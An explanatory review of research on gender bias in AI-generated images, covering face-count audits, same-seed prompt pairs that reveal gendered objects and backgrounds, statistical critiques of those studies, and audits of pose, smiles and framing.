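# Gender bias in AI-generated images beyond the face: objects, backgrounds, composition and the scope of audits

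## What a face count measures and what it leaves out

Gender bias in AI-generated images is a systematic difference in how often, or in what way, an image generator shows women and men. An image generator, also called a text-to-image model, is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. People use these programs to illustrate news, textbooks and advertisements. Researchers have been checking the pictures for stereotypes since about 2022, mostly by counting how many men and women appear in pictures of, for example, doctors or nurses. But a picture of a doctor also has a setting, lighting, a camera angle and perhaps an object in the doctor's hands. These can also vary with gender, and a count of men and women does not record them.

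### From prompt to picture

Current generators share a three-stage design, described in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026). First, a text encoder converts the prompt into a text embedding, a list of numbers that guides the rest of the process. A second network then makes the picture. In a diffusion model, the most common kind, this network starts from random noise, like the static on an untuned television, and at each denoising step it estimates the noise and removes some of it. The network works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands to full size at the end.

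The seed is the number that fixes the starting noise. The generator reproduces the same picture if the prompt, seed and settings stay the same, but changing the seed gives a different engineer in a different office. A prompt can therefore produce many different pictures, and any one of them is weak evidence about the full range.

Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, pointed out that any description of reasonable length omits most visual detail. "A monkey cutting a cake" doesn't mention a knife, and few prompts specify the direction of the light or the height of the camera. An image model usually has to depict something for these details anyway, and Hutchinson and colleagues argued that it will probably rely on correlations in its training data, including stereotypes.

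That position paper gave examples but no measurements. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) have since observed an image model filling in details that the prompt leaves out. They trained a language model to answer questions about the finished image from the internal activity of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, partway through its 28 steps. The prompt "capital letter a", for instance, produced a dark green letter, though the prompt specified no colour. By step 6, their system could already answer many questions about unspecified details. Layout, lighting and viewpoint were readable early, while clothing, hair and colour became much clearer later.

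The prompt "a photo of an engineer" leaves many details of the image unstated, including the engineer's gender, the hard hat, the spanner and the office. The last three are unmentioned objects, meaning things in the image that the prompt did not name.

### How to count faces

A face count is an audit that classifies the apparent gender, skin tone or age of the people in generated images and compares the totals with a target. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, break the gender version into three steps. The auditor writes neutral prompts, meaning prompts that do not state the person's gender; generates many images from each; and runs a classifier over the images to get the split. If a prompt yields *m* images of men and *f* images of women, its skew is

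|*m* − *f*| / (*m* + *f*)

and the average over all prompts is the model's score. Zero means an even split on every prompt, and 1 means that each prompt produced only one gender. The absolute value matters: without it, a generator that drew only male pilots and only female nurses could come out as unbiased.

That formula's target is a 50/50 split. The usual alternative is to compare the images with the real workforce. Naik and Nushi did this in an earlier audit, cited by Smith and colleagues, and found that only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of the US figures.

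The gender classifier is the unreliable part of a face count. Lyu and colleagues had people label 6,000 images from three open models by hand. On average, 64% showed a man and 24% a woman. The labellers could not assign a gender to the remaining 12% or so, because the image showed several people, nobody, or someone from behind. The researchers then ran seven automatic detectors on the same images. One overstated a model's bias by 27%, mainly because it discarded most of the clear images, and all seven misclassified women more often than men. Among the dedicated face-analysis tools, the commercial service Face++ had the largest gap, classifying 98% of the men and 77% of the women correctly. These errors look fixable, since a detector that Lyu and colleagues built from existing parts, which finds faces before classifying gender, came within about 1.2% of the hand-labelled bias score on all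 three models.

### Two audits from 2026

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, ran the procedure on four generations of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open models. They took 20 occupations, wrote 5 neutral phrasings for each, and generated 20 images per phrasing on each model, 8,000 in all. DeepFace, an off-the-shelf face-analysis program, labelled 76.4% of them as men. Gupta and Brown also compared the share of women with US labour statistics, occupation by occupation:

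| Model | Images showing men | Mean gap in women's share, all 20 jobs | Mean gap, 10 historically female jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 77.0% | −27.1 points | −41.1 points |
| SD 2.1 | 77.3% | −27.6 points | −39.8 points |
| SDXL | 81.0% | −31.2 points | −45.9 points |
| SD 3 Medium | 70.1% | −20.4 points | −26.0 points |

The gaps are widest in jobs where women are most common in real life. Women make up 92% of US hair stylists but only 31% of the hair stylists in SDXL's images. Across the ten historically female jobs, 57.6% of the images showed men.

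Gupta and Brown checked only 50 of DeepFace's gender labels by hand and agreed with 48. DeepFace also assigned a gender to every image, although Lyu and colleagues' human labellers could not decide in 12% of cases. Even if one image in eight was undecidable and DeepFace labelled all of those as men, men would still make up about 73% of the rest, so the overall finding that most images show men would hold. Results for individual occupations near an even split are less reliable, as Gupta and Brown warn.

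An audit's choice of target can matter more than its choice of classifier. Women appeared in 65% of SD 1.5's nurse images, which is 15 points too high if the target is parity but 22 points too low if the target is the US workforce, where 87% of nurses are women. The images can't show which target is right, and Smith and colleagues fairly complain that auditors seldom justify the one they pick.

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) used prompts that named no occupation: "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone", each with the word "photorealistic" added. Each prompt ran 400 times on each of two commercial systems in late January 2026. Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced women 93.7% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced men 70.6% of the time. Women make up 61.5% of the 3,200 images combined, but this average hides the two systems' opposite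 skews.

The gender split also depended on the prompt's wording. GPT Image 1.5 drew a man in 99.2% of cases for "a human being", but a woman in 72.5% of cases for "someone". The classifier labelled about 96% of the people white in both systems' images. Balestri suggests that Google may have over-corrected an older male skew, which is possible, but nobody outside the company can check this from the images.

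A tilt towards men is common elsewhere. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports 73.9% men in a small set of 134 Midjourney images generated from gender-neutral job prompts. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), which covers 3,217 prompts and about 2.3 million usable images, finds a male default across activities, objects and contexts as well as jobs. Gemini's results show that this tilt is not inevitable. A face count applies only to the model and prompts that produced it.

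### Why counting became the standard

*Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers. Of these, 32 dealt with gender, and 23 of those 32 dealt with occupations. The survey lists three papers under stereotypical objects such as ties and handbags, but one of the three still measured people, by checking which gender appeared when the prompt named the item. Only 6 of the 36 papers covered more than two genders.

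Audits focus on occupations partly because it is convenient. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) attributes this focus partly to the many ready-made prompt lists and partly to how prominent job-related bias is in society. Labour statistics also provide a target for comparison. For *Stable Bias* (2023), one of the early large audits, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues took 146 professions and their real gender shares from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. To compare images, they deliberately chose a numerical representation that concentrates on the person depicted, which was sensible for their question but left the surroundings out of the measurement.

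A face count is the right tool for measuring who appears when the prompt doesn't specify gender. Someone who asks for a judge and gets a man learns nothing about bias from that one image, since many judges are men. An auditor has to count faces across many images to find that the generator almost never draws a woman judge. The method also works on closed systems, requires no theory of what a stereotype looks like, and yields a number that people can compare across versions (SDXL, for example, did worse than the model before it).

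### A perfect score with a 60-point gap

The trouble comes when people read the count as a measure of gender bias in the image as a whole. Write *c* for the prompt, *G* for the gender of the person shown and *D* for some other detail, say that the person is holding a tool. Then

P(*G*, *D* | *c*) = P(*G* | *c*) × P(*D* | *G*, *c*)

The share of images that show a woman with a tool equals the share that show a woman times the share of those women who hold a tool. A face count estimates the first factor, P(*G* | *c*). The rest of the image is biased if the second factor, P(*D* | *G*, *c*), differs between men and women. As long as both genders appear, any value of P(*G* | *c*) is compatible with any value of P(*D* | *G*, *c*).

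A face count measures the balance of men and women in a set of images, but not differences in how they are shown. In a hypothetical set of 100 generated images of engineers, 50 show men and 50 show women, so the skew (the share of men minus the share of women) is zero. But 40 of the men (80%) and 10 of the women (20%) hold tools, a gap of 60 percentage points. In a second set of 100, with 90 men and 10 women, the skew is 0.8, but there is no gap in tools because 72 of the men and 8 of the women hold them, which is 80% of each group.

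Balancing the number of men and women in generated images does not necessarily remove bias from the rest of the picture. Suppose a generator draws 90 male and 10 female engineers, and gives tools to 80% of the men and 20% of the women, so 74 engineers have tools. Its developer then rebalances the output to 50 men and 50 women. If the two rates stay the same, which would have to be checked, 50 engineers would have tools. The output would pass an audit that only counts faces, but 80% of the women would still be drawn without tools.

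The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "depiction bias" for differences in how a generator shows people of different genders, and in its experiments men were more often given the tools of the role. Balestri found a similar difference by accident, only because make-up shifts a measurement of skin tone. The women in the images often wore blush and warm-toned make-up, while the men more often appeared in flatter or cooler light. The gender percentages from the same 3,200 images do not reflect this difference.

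In some audits, researchers could not have seen much beyond the face even if they had looked. For example, one of Gupta and Brown's five prompt phrasings asks for a headshot, which crops out the hands and most of the room.

### Three cases

A neutral prompt fixes neither P(*G* | *c*) nor P(*D* | *G*, *c*), so in principle an auditor can estimate both from one batch of images. In practice, a lopsided gender count can prevent this. SD 1.5 and SD 3 Medium each produced 100 men in 100 images of programmers, so those batches contain no women to compare with them. The estimates can also be circular, because the auditor has to infer gender from the image, and a classifier that uses the whole scene may rely on the same tools or clothes whose distribution the auditor is trying to measure.

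A prompt that states the gender, such as "a photo of a woman engineer", removes both problems. But the four generators that Chakraborty and colleagues tested drew the requested gender in 97 to 100% of images, so that, as they put it, "there is nothing left to count". Any remaining bias is in the other details of the image. To find it, an auditor can use a same-seed pair, which is two images generated from the same starting noise with prompts that differ only in the gender word. However, adding "woman" to the prompt also changes the text embedding, so the women a generator draws on request may look different from those it draws for a neutral prompt. Results from stated-gender prompts are therefore good evidence about those prompts but only indirect evidence about neutral ones.

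Some images contain no person, such as an engineer's desk or a child's bedroom. A face count discards these, and Lyu and colleagues group them with low-quality images, which is reasonable when the aim is to count people. *G* is no longer a property of the picture, but the prompt can still specify gender, so an auditor can compare "a girl's bedroom" with "a boy's bedroom" much as they would compare a pair of engineers. If the prompt doesn't mention gender either, the auditor has no two groups to compare and must decide beforehand which objects or colours count as masculine or feminine, which people can reasonably disagree about.

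## Objects and layout when only the gender word changes

Generating two images from the same seed and changing only the gender word in the prompt shows how that word affects the rest of the picture. Experiments with such pairs on early versions of Stable Diffusion found differences in clothes, food, sports and backgrounds, mostly in things the prompt didn't specify.

### Ties and handbags

Mannering (2023) ran an early, small version of the experiment in *Analysing Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models using Object Detection*. Mannering wrote 50 prompt templates that refer to an object only vaguely, such as "Things owned by a man", and filled each with "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl". Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DALL·E mini, a lightweight model, each produced 1,000 images from these prompts. An object detector, a program that finds and names things in a picture, then listed what the images contained.

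In Stable Diffusion's images, the detector found 38 ties with male prompts and 5 with female ones. It found 7 handbags with male prompts and 25 with female ones, and all nine bicycles came from male prompts. Many of the other counts are tiny. Mannering lists cups among the female-leaning objects, but the counts were 2 for male prompts and 7 for female ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

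Mannering also compared the full lists of objects with a chi-square test, which gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if gender had no effect. The p-value was 0.000009 for Stable Diffusion and 0.04 for DALL·E mini. Mannering took the higher value as a sign of less bias, but acknowledged that the detector had simply found fewer objects in DALL·E mini's images.

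The second explanation is probably right. A p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap, and the detector found about 460 objects other than people in Stable Diffusion's images but only about 160 in DALL·E mini's. The tie counts were almost the same in both models (38 to 5 and 33 to 5). These results don't show that DALL·E mini was less biased, and the same confusion between significance and size affects the larger study that followed.

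### 73,000 prompts in three versions

In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) used ordinary sentences instead of templates, taking captions from four public captioned-image datasets (GCC, COCO, TextCaps and Flickr30k). They kept only captions that contained "person" or "people" and no other word for a human, such as "boy", "officer" or "tourist". They then replaced these words with "man" or "men" for a masculine version and "woman" or "women" for a feminine one.

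For a fifth set, ChatGPT wrote sentences about professions, such as "an ecologist studies the ecosystem in a lush green forest", and the researchers put "male" or "female" before the profession.

Wu and colleagues used 72,996 triplets, each with a neutral, a masculine and a feminine prompt. They ran the prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1, using the same seed within each triplet, and generated about 234,000 images per model. Two thirds of the images came from COCO prompts. An automatic pipeline then suggested names for the objects in each image, located them and traced their outlines. *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) reports further results.

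They summarise each object with a bias score:

score = *M* / (*M* + *r* × *F*)

*M* and *F* are the numbers of times the detector found the object in the masculine and feminine images. The factor *r* is the ratio of masculine to feminine prompts, which is 1 in this experiment because every triplet has one of each. A score of 1 means the object appeared only with masculine prompts, 0 means only with feminine prompts, and 0.5 means equally often with both.

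If the detector finds 30 umbrellas in the masculine images and 90 in the feminine ones, the score is 30 / (30 + 90) = 0.25. A score of 0.25 means the object was detected three times as often in images from feminine prompts. Counts of 3 and 9 would give the same score but would be much weaker evidence.

These are some of the scores for Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the Flickr30k prompts. The last column converts each score into a ratio.

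| Detected object | Bias score | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Bow tie | 1.00 | nearly all masculine |
| Baseball team | 0.91 | 10 to 1 masculine |
| Skateboarder | 0.89 | 8 to 1 masculine |
| Golfer | 0.86 | 6 to 1 masculine |
| Child | 0.31 | 2 to 1 feminine |
| Cotton candy | 0.31 | 2 to 1 feminine |
| Meal | 0.25 | 3 to 1 feminine |
| Salad | 0.22 | 3.5 to 1 feminine |
| Family | 0.11 | 8 to 1 feminine |
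| Bikini | 0.01 | nearly all feminine |

The clothing scores are the most extreme and the least surprising. Wu and colleagues say that a link between women and dresses may be harmless, while a link between women and kitchens might not be. Their method finds differences, but people have to judge whether those differences are harmful.

Some of the detector's "objects" are people, such as "golfer" and "businessman", or hair, such as "beard" and "ponytail". If a prompt asks for a man and the picture shows a beard, the model has followed the prompt. Chakraborty and colleagues leave hair and facial hair out of their measure of depiction bias for this reason. The scores for food, children and family are better evidence of bias, since the word "woman" or "man" in a prompt doesn't imply any of them.

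### Backgrounds, and scores that rest on five detections

The surroundings also changed. With the COCO prompts, basements and cabinets were more common in the masculine images, and dinner parties and passenger trains in the feminine ones. With TextCaps, the masculine images had more grass, buildings and fields, and the feminine images had more parks, carpets and shops. With GCC on Stable Diffusion 2.0, stone buildings scored 1 and tennis courts 0.63, while dirt fields scored 0.17 and backdrops 0.15.

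In these lists, basements and cabinets lean masculine while parks and dirt fields lean feminine, so the lists don't support a general pattern of women indoors and men outdoors. Wu and colleagues say that the particular settings depend on what the prompts are about.

The GCC background scores also rest on very little data. For this chart, the researchers dropped an object only if its highest count was below 5. Dirt field, musical instrument and two other items all score 0.17, which is what one detection against five would give. Larger counts in the same ratio would give the same score, but finding it for four unrelated items suggests that the counts are small. The score of 1 for stone building could come from five detections against none, out of roughly 2,000 images for each gender. The Flickr30k scores in the table are more reliable because the cut-off was 20 and the gaps for family and baseball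 team are large.

### Named and unmentioned objects

Wu and colleagues tested whether a gender gap is more likely in things that the prompt leaves open. They sorted objects by whether the prompt names them and whether a word of the prompt guided that part of the picture. During denoising, the model draws on different words for different regions, and software can turn this into a map for each word. An object counts as guided if more than 70% of its area falls inside the map of a single word. For people the threshold is 25%, because the map for "woman" may cover only her face.

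The two criteria give four groups, and a fifth holds words that the detector couldn't match to anything in the picture. The researchers illustrate them with the prompt "young women having a picnic at the park during daytime":

| Group | Named in the prompt | Guided by a word | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly guided | yes | yes | picnic |
| Explicitly independent | yes | no | park |
| Implicitly guided | no | yes | basket, blanket |
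| Implicitly independent | no | no | grass |
| Hidden | yes | not found in the picture | daytime |

Most objects in a generated image are not named in the prompt. In GCC, on Stable Diffusion 2.0, the explicitly guided group has 155 kinds of object and the implicitly guided group has 1,059. Implicitly guided objects are often clothes and belongings, such as shirts and microphones, presumably because they overlap with the region guided by the word for the person. Implicitly independent objects are more often scenery, such as trees, roads and crowds.

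Wu and colleagues then ran a chi-square test on each group, asking whether the mix of objects differed between the three versions of the prompts. These are the p-values for Stable Diffusion 2.0, with the prompt sets in order of size:

| Prompt set | Images | Named, guided | Named, not guided | Unmentioned, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | 6,270 | 0.75 | 0.65 | below 0.00001 |
| TextCaps | 12,123 | 0.998 | 0.80 | below 0.00001 |
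| Profession | 12,165 | 0.24 | 0.93 | below 0.00001 |
| Flickr30k | 49,521 | 0.70 | 0.39 | below 0.00001 |
| COCO | 153,657 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 |

The differences are significant in all five sets for unmentioned objects, but only in COCO for named ones. The other two models show the same pattern. Wu and colleagues conclude that Stable Diffusion draws the objects named in the prompt regardless of gender and relies on gender cues to fill in the rest. They advise users to name more objects in their prompts.

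This is plausible, because a prompt that names a guitar should produce one whoever is playing it, while a prompt that doesn't leaves the choice to the model's learned associations. But the p-values are weaker support than they look, because COCO, the exception, is also by far the largest set. Named objects may differ slightly in the four smaller sets too, and the non-significant results there could just mean that those sets are too small for the test to detect the difference.

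The smaller sets have little data on named objects. In the Profession set, 15% of images contain an explicitly guided object, while 98% contain an implicitly guided one. In GCC, guitars are the most common explicitly guided object, with 240 detections, while shirts are the most common implicitly guided object, with 668. The conclusion that named objects appear at similar rates may be true, but the published tests don't establish it. Estimating the size of the gap in each group, with a margin of error, would be more useful than reporting another p-value.

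### How much a significant difference tells

Suppose a chair appears in 50% of the masculine images and 51% of the feminine ones. A standard test would give a p-value of about 0.001 for COCO, which has 51,219 images for each gender, and about 0.5 for GCC, which has 2,090. The COCO result would be highly significant and the GCC result would not be significant, even though the bias is the same size in both.

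Chi-square tests also assume that each count is an independent observation, but objects in the same picture aren't independent. If the word "woman" moves a scene from a street to a restaurant, the detector may find a table, a chair, a plate and a glass. The test counts this single change as four pieces of evidence, so the p-values for unmentioned objects are too small, by an unknown amount.

For named objects, the test probably has the opposite error and can miss a real difference. The three versions of a prompt share their seed and nearly all their words, so if one shows a guitar, the others probably do too. Their totals therefore match more closely than those of three unrelated samples would. This may be why eleven of the twelve p-values for explicitly guided objects in TextCaps, across the three models, are above 0.96. If so, the tests exaggerate the contrast between named and unmentioned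 objects, because they understate differences for named objects and overstate them for unmentioned ones.

The main result holds despite these problems. Families were eight times as common with feminine prompts in Flickr30k, and a flaw in the chi-square test could not produce that ratio. The evidence that gender changes the objects in a picture comes from the ratios, and the p-values add little to it.

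### What the shared seed can establish

The shared seed is the strongest part of the design. In a neutral batch, an auditor who finds more aprons on women can't tell whether the model links aprons to women or whether both occur with some third feature of the picture. In a same-seed pair, the researcher changes only the gender word, so the average difference over thousands of prompts is the effect of that word on these models.

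Changing any word in a prompt can alter the picture, so replacing "person" with "individual" would change some objects too. Wu and colleagues didn't test a swap like that, so their chi-square results can't separate the effect of gender from the effect of rewording. This matters most for the comparisons with neutral prompts and less for large gaps between "man" and "woman", because there is no obvious reason why an arbitrary rewording would consistently add families to the images for one word across thousands of prompts.

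Some of the swaps also went wrong. In one example triplet in Wu and colleagues' 2023 preprint, the neutral prompt is "a small group of people hikes through a forest", and the masculine version is "a small men of people hikes through a forest", with "men" replacing "group" instead of "people". The masculine and feminine versions still differ only in the gender word, so they can still be compared with each other, but not with the neutral version. The researchers don't report how many prompts have this fault.

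### Is a "person" a man?

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the neutral image is more like the masculine or the feminine one. To compare objects, they counted how many of each kind the detector found in each image and compared the counts using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two images contain the same objects in the same proportions and 0 when they have none in common. The neutral images were closer to the masculine ones in all 15 combinations of model and prompt set, though the gaps were small, between 0.014 and 0.043.

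Most of the prompts had run with a single seed, so the researchers repeated the test with one prompt and many seeds. They used Stable Diffusion 2.0 to generate neutral, masculine and feminine versions of "person looks at the falling balloons at the conclusion" from 1,000 seeds. The neutral images were more similar to the masculine images (0.773) than to the feminine ones (0.733). Objects not mentioned in the prompt again differed significantly by gender. There were fewer than five named objects, too few to test, so this repeat can't show whether naming an object removes the gap.

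The preprint and the conference paper sum up the finding as "person = man". A simpler explanation than a masculine default in the objects themselves is that the model mostly draws men when the prompt says "person". Gupta and Brown counted faces in Stable Diffusion 2.1 images across 20 occupations and found that 77% were men. If an image from a neutral prompt shows a man, it will look more like the image from the masculine version of that prompt.

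Some invented numbers show that this could account for the whole gap. Suppose that two images of the balloon scene have an object similarity of 0.80 when they show the same gender and 0.70 when they don't, and that 70% of the neutral images show men. The neutral images would then have an average similarity of

0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.77

to the masculine images and

0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.73

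to the feminine ones. These match the published figures to two decimal places, without any masculine default beyond the number of men.

So the similarity result may largely reflect the face count. An auditor could test this by checking whether, in only the neutral images that show women, the surroundings look more like those in the masculine or the feminine versions. If they looked more like the masculine ones, the masculine default would extend to the setting. The published results don't include this comparison, although the images needed for it already exist.

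(Wu and colleagues found the same lean towards masculine prompts inside the model, in the text embeddings and in the output of the last denoising step.)

### What "layout" means here

The claim about layout is based on six measures of similarity between whole images. Two compare structure, meaning the local patterns of light and dark. Three compare numerical summaries from neural networks trained on images, and the sixth is based on the best match between patches. Applying all six to five prompt sets and three models gives 90 comparisons.

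Wu and colleagues write that the neutral images were closer to the masculine ones in all datasets and all models, but their table shows this in only 83 of 90 comparisons. One of the seven exceptions is a tiny difference in the patch measure. The other six come from CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, and occur on all three models in COCO and Flickr30k, the two largest prompt sets. The differences are small, but the measure that is arguably most sensitive to what a picture is about places the neutral images closer to the feminine ones in most of the data.

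The study is good evidence about objects but only suggestive about layout, because none of its six measures isolates layout. A different face, haircut or jacket lowers the similarity between two images even if the person stands in the same spot. The table also doesn't compare the masculine and feminine images directly, which is the comparison readers would most want. The researchers print example pictures in which the arrangement visibly changes, and it would be odd if the setting changed and the arrangement never did. But they didn't measure where the person stands, how large they appear or what the camera angle is.

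### The masculine cocktail dress

The result for "cocktail dress" on Stable Diffusion 1.4 looks like a mistake. Its bias score is 0.95 with several of the prompt sets, which means the detector found it about 19 times as often with masculine prompts as with feminine ones. In a chart for TextCaps, the score is 1.00. The high score can't be a simple misprint, because it appears for several prompt sets and in both the chart and the text.

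The other items at the masculine end of the TextCaps chart are suits, beards, bow ties and ties, while plain "dress" scores 0.09, which is strongly feminine. The detector probably applied the label "cocktail dress" to men's formal wear, perhaps to dinner jackets, since Stable Diffusion is unlikely to have put hundreds of men in cocktail dresses while giving ordinary dresses to women. Looking at the pictures could settle this. Wu and colleagues list the "cocktail dress" score without comment, although they warn in general that the detector makes errors and may have gender biases of its own.

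Their check of the detector couldn't have caught this. They asked people whether the nouns from the prompts were visible in 100 images. Of the 346 nouns, the detector reported 235, and people agreed with 227 of those, or 97%. That is a good result, but it covers only things the prompts named, which leaves out the cocktail dress, salads, families and stone buildings.

Any labeling errors probably affect clothing most, because the detector may name the same garment differently depending on who is wearing it. A dark jacket could be labeled a "suit" on a man and a "coat" on a woman, which would create a gender gap out of identical clothes. This seems less likely for an object such as a salad. The clothing scores are the most extreme in the study, but their details are the least reliable.

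### Newer models

All three versions of Stable Diffusion in this study date from 2022, and image generators have changed a great deal since then. The closest study to a repeat is by Chakraborty and colleagues, who generated same-seed pairs of images of men and women in 20 occupations, using Stable Diffusion 2.0 and three later models (Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and PixArt-Σ). Hoses, mops, gavels and controls were among the tools that appeared more often with men. Men also had more watches and glasses, though the prompts didn't call for them.

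The statistics also suit the question better. Chakraborty and colleagues compute the difference within each pair and estimate its uncertainty by resampling the seeds. As a check, they score two unrelated images of the same gender, which gives 0.00. The average gap between the man and the woman, in standard deviations, is 0.42 for Stable Diffusion 2.0, 0.56 for FLUX.1-dev, 0.61 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 0.83 for PixArt-Σ.

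The oldest model therefore has the smallest gap. The gaps are not a reliable basis for ranking the models, because the score combines objects with activity, gaze and framing, and each model's gap is relative to its own spread. Still, the figures show no sign that the problem faded after 2022.

Two other studies are consistent with these findings but don't test the same thing. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* reverses the design by naming an object in the prompt and counting who appears with it. Prompts about clothing and accessories mostly produced women, and prompts about technical objects mostly produced men, on models that include Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-schnell. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) found that four recent models still add a job's typical clothes and tools in unrelated settings, but the study didn't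 vary the gender word.

Researchers would need new tools to repeat the five-group analysis exactly on current models, because the word maps come from a part of the older Stable Diffusion design that Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 have replaced. But they could test the distinction between named and unmentioned objects on any generator, since that needs only the prompt and a detector. If a commercial system doesn't let them fix the seed, they can compare large batches of images instead of pairs.

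## Pose, gaze and framing when the prompt states the gender

An object count can show that two engineers both have a spanner, but not that one is tightening a bolt while the other smiles at the camera. Researchers have measured smiles, head angles and clothes in generated images since 2023. In the earlier audits, they chose these features in advance, so they could find gender differences only in those features. Chakraborty and colleagues instead derived the features for their audit, POSE, from the images.

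### Smiles and tilted heads

*Smiling Women Pitching Down* (2023) examined 15,300 images of 153 occupations from DALL·E 2, an early OpenAI generator. Smiles and downward-tilted heads were more common among the women than the men, especially in jobs that women dominate, and the bias was stronger than in Google Images. In *Bias in Generative AI* (2024), women smiled more than men in images from three generators, while the men looked older and angrier. In *The Digital Mirror* (2025), 72.9% of the 192 women in job images from DALL·E 3 and Ideogram smiled, compared with 29.5% of the 410 men.

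The prompts in these audits did not specify gender, so the smiling gap could arise because women and men were shown in different jobs. Suppose every generated nurse smiles and no generated judge does. If most of the nurses are women and most of the judges are men, women will smile more on average, even though men and women in the same job smile equally often.

Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, avoided this problem by stating the gender and leaving out the job. In March and April 2025 they generated 768 images with the prompts "color portrait photograph of a man" and "color portrait photograph of a woman", split evenly between three platforms. Men's faces filled 13% of the picture on average and women's 10%. Women's heads tilted sideways by 7.7 degrees and men's by 5.6. The platforms differed a lot, though:

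| | DALL·E 3 | Midjourney 6.1 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's faces fill more of the picture | yes | yes | no difference |
| Women's heads tilt further sideways | yes, strongly | no clear difference | yes, slightly |
| People who smile | 100% | 0.8% | 97.3% |
| Women's smiles are more intense | yes | too few smiles to compare | yes |

Weinmann and colleagues had planned to record only whether each person smiled. That would have shown no gender gap, because nearly everyone smiled on two platforms and almost nobody did on the third. They measured the curve of the lips instead and found that women's smiles were stronger.

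This study measured sideways head tilt, although Chakraborty and colleagues cite it as confirming that generators draw women with their heads tilted down. The downward tilt in DALL·E 2's images therefore still needs to be replicated.

### A man in a dress

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models*, looked at clothes. They chose 15 items, such as boots, ties and dresses, and generated images of "a man" or "a woman" in 16 situations, such as riding a bike. Paid annotators then checked which items each picture showed. The score for a model is the average gap over the 15 items, ignoring its direction:

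score = (1/15) × Σ |*f*(woman) − *f*(man)|

Here *f* is the share of images in which the item appears. The score was 0.07 for Stable Diffusion (an average gap of 7 percentage points), 0.05 for DALL·E 2 and 0.02 for CogView2, another early model. Suits appeared more often in images of men, and dresses in images of women. Jeans appeared more often in images of women in DALL·E 2, but in images of men in Stable Diffusion.

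This kind of score can't fall below zero, so chance alone raises it. Each model produced only 80 images per gender, and the average item appeared in about 6% of CogView2's images. At that sample size and frequency, a model with no bias could score up to about 0.03, so CogView2's 0.02 is not evidence of a gap.

Zhang and colleagues then named the item in the prompt, as in "a man in boots standing on a skateboard". The scores rose to between 0.12 and 0.18, well above chance. The gap grew for all 15 items on CogView2, 11 on Stable Diffusion and 9 on DALL·E 2. None of the models could reliably generate a man in a dress, and two had difficulty generating a woman in a tie.

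This complicates Wu and colleagues' advice that users name more objects in their prompts. Naming an item closes the gap if the model can draw it on anyone, as DALL·E 2 did with jeans, shorts and suits, but widens the gap if the model can draw it on only one gender.

### Who gets the senior job

Wan and Chang (2024), in *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, asked DALL·E 3 for pictures of two people, for example a CEO on the left and an assistant on the right. Their prompts named the jobs but not the genders. A picture of one man and one woman is balanced in a count of faces by gender whichever of them is the CEO, so they recorded who had which job.

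They tested 20 jobs that people associate with men and 20 that people associate with women. Their scores convert into the share of people who were drawn as women:

| | Jobs associated with women | Jobs associated with men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person per image | 75% | 65% | 10 points |
| Two people per image | 72.5% | 25% | 47 points |

DALL·E 3 mostly drew women when it drew one person, whatever the job, but when it drew two people, it usually showed a man in the male-associated job. An audit of single portraits would have missed most of this stereotyping.

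The same happened, less strongly, with senior and junior roles in the same field, where the gap rose from 5 to 19 points. Wan and Chang added a clause to the prompt saying that anyone could hold either role regardless of gender. This moved the gap from 19 points to −11, meaning women got the senior role more often than men. Using a language model to review a batch of images and write corrections for the next batch worked better, reducing the gap to 5 points.

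### An audit without a checklist

POSE is an open-vocabulary audit, which draws its list of features from the images instead of fixing it in advance. Chakraborty and colleagues used prompts such as "a realistic photograph of a woman working as an electrician" and generated the matching image of a man from the same seed. Their 20 jobs range from electrician, where 2.9% of US workers are women, to hairdresser, where 92.1% are. For each job and each of the four models, they generated 50 pairs to find gender gaps and another 50 to test corrections. They also generated 50 pairs per model with no job in the prompt.

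To build the list, they gave the images to Gemini 3.5 Flash, a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures. Gemini described each image under eight headings: activity, gaze, expression, body, framing, attire, grooming and objects. They told it to write "the person" throughout and never to infer gender, age, attractiveness or competence.

Software then removed the remaining gendered words from the descriptions and grouped similar phrases, such as different ways of describing someone holding a clipboard. It kept a phrase if it occurred in at least 8% of the men's or the women's images for a job. This produced 533 to 599 features per model. Gemini then processed the images again and marked each feature as present or absent, because a free description can leave out something clearly visible.

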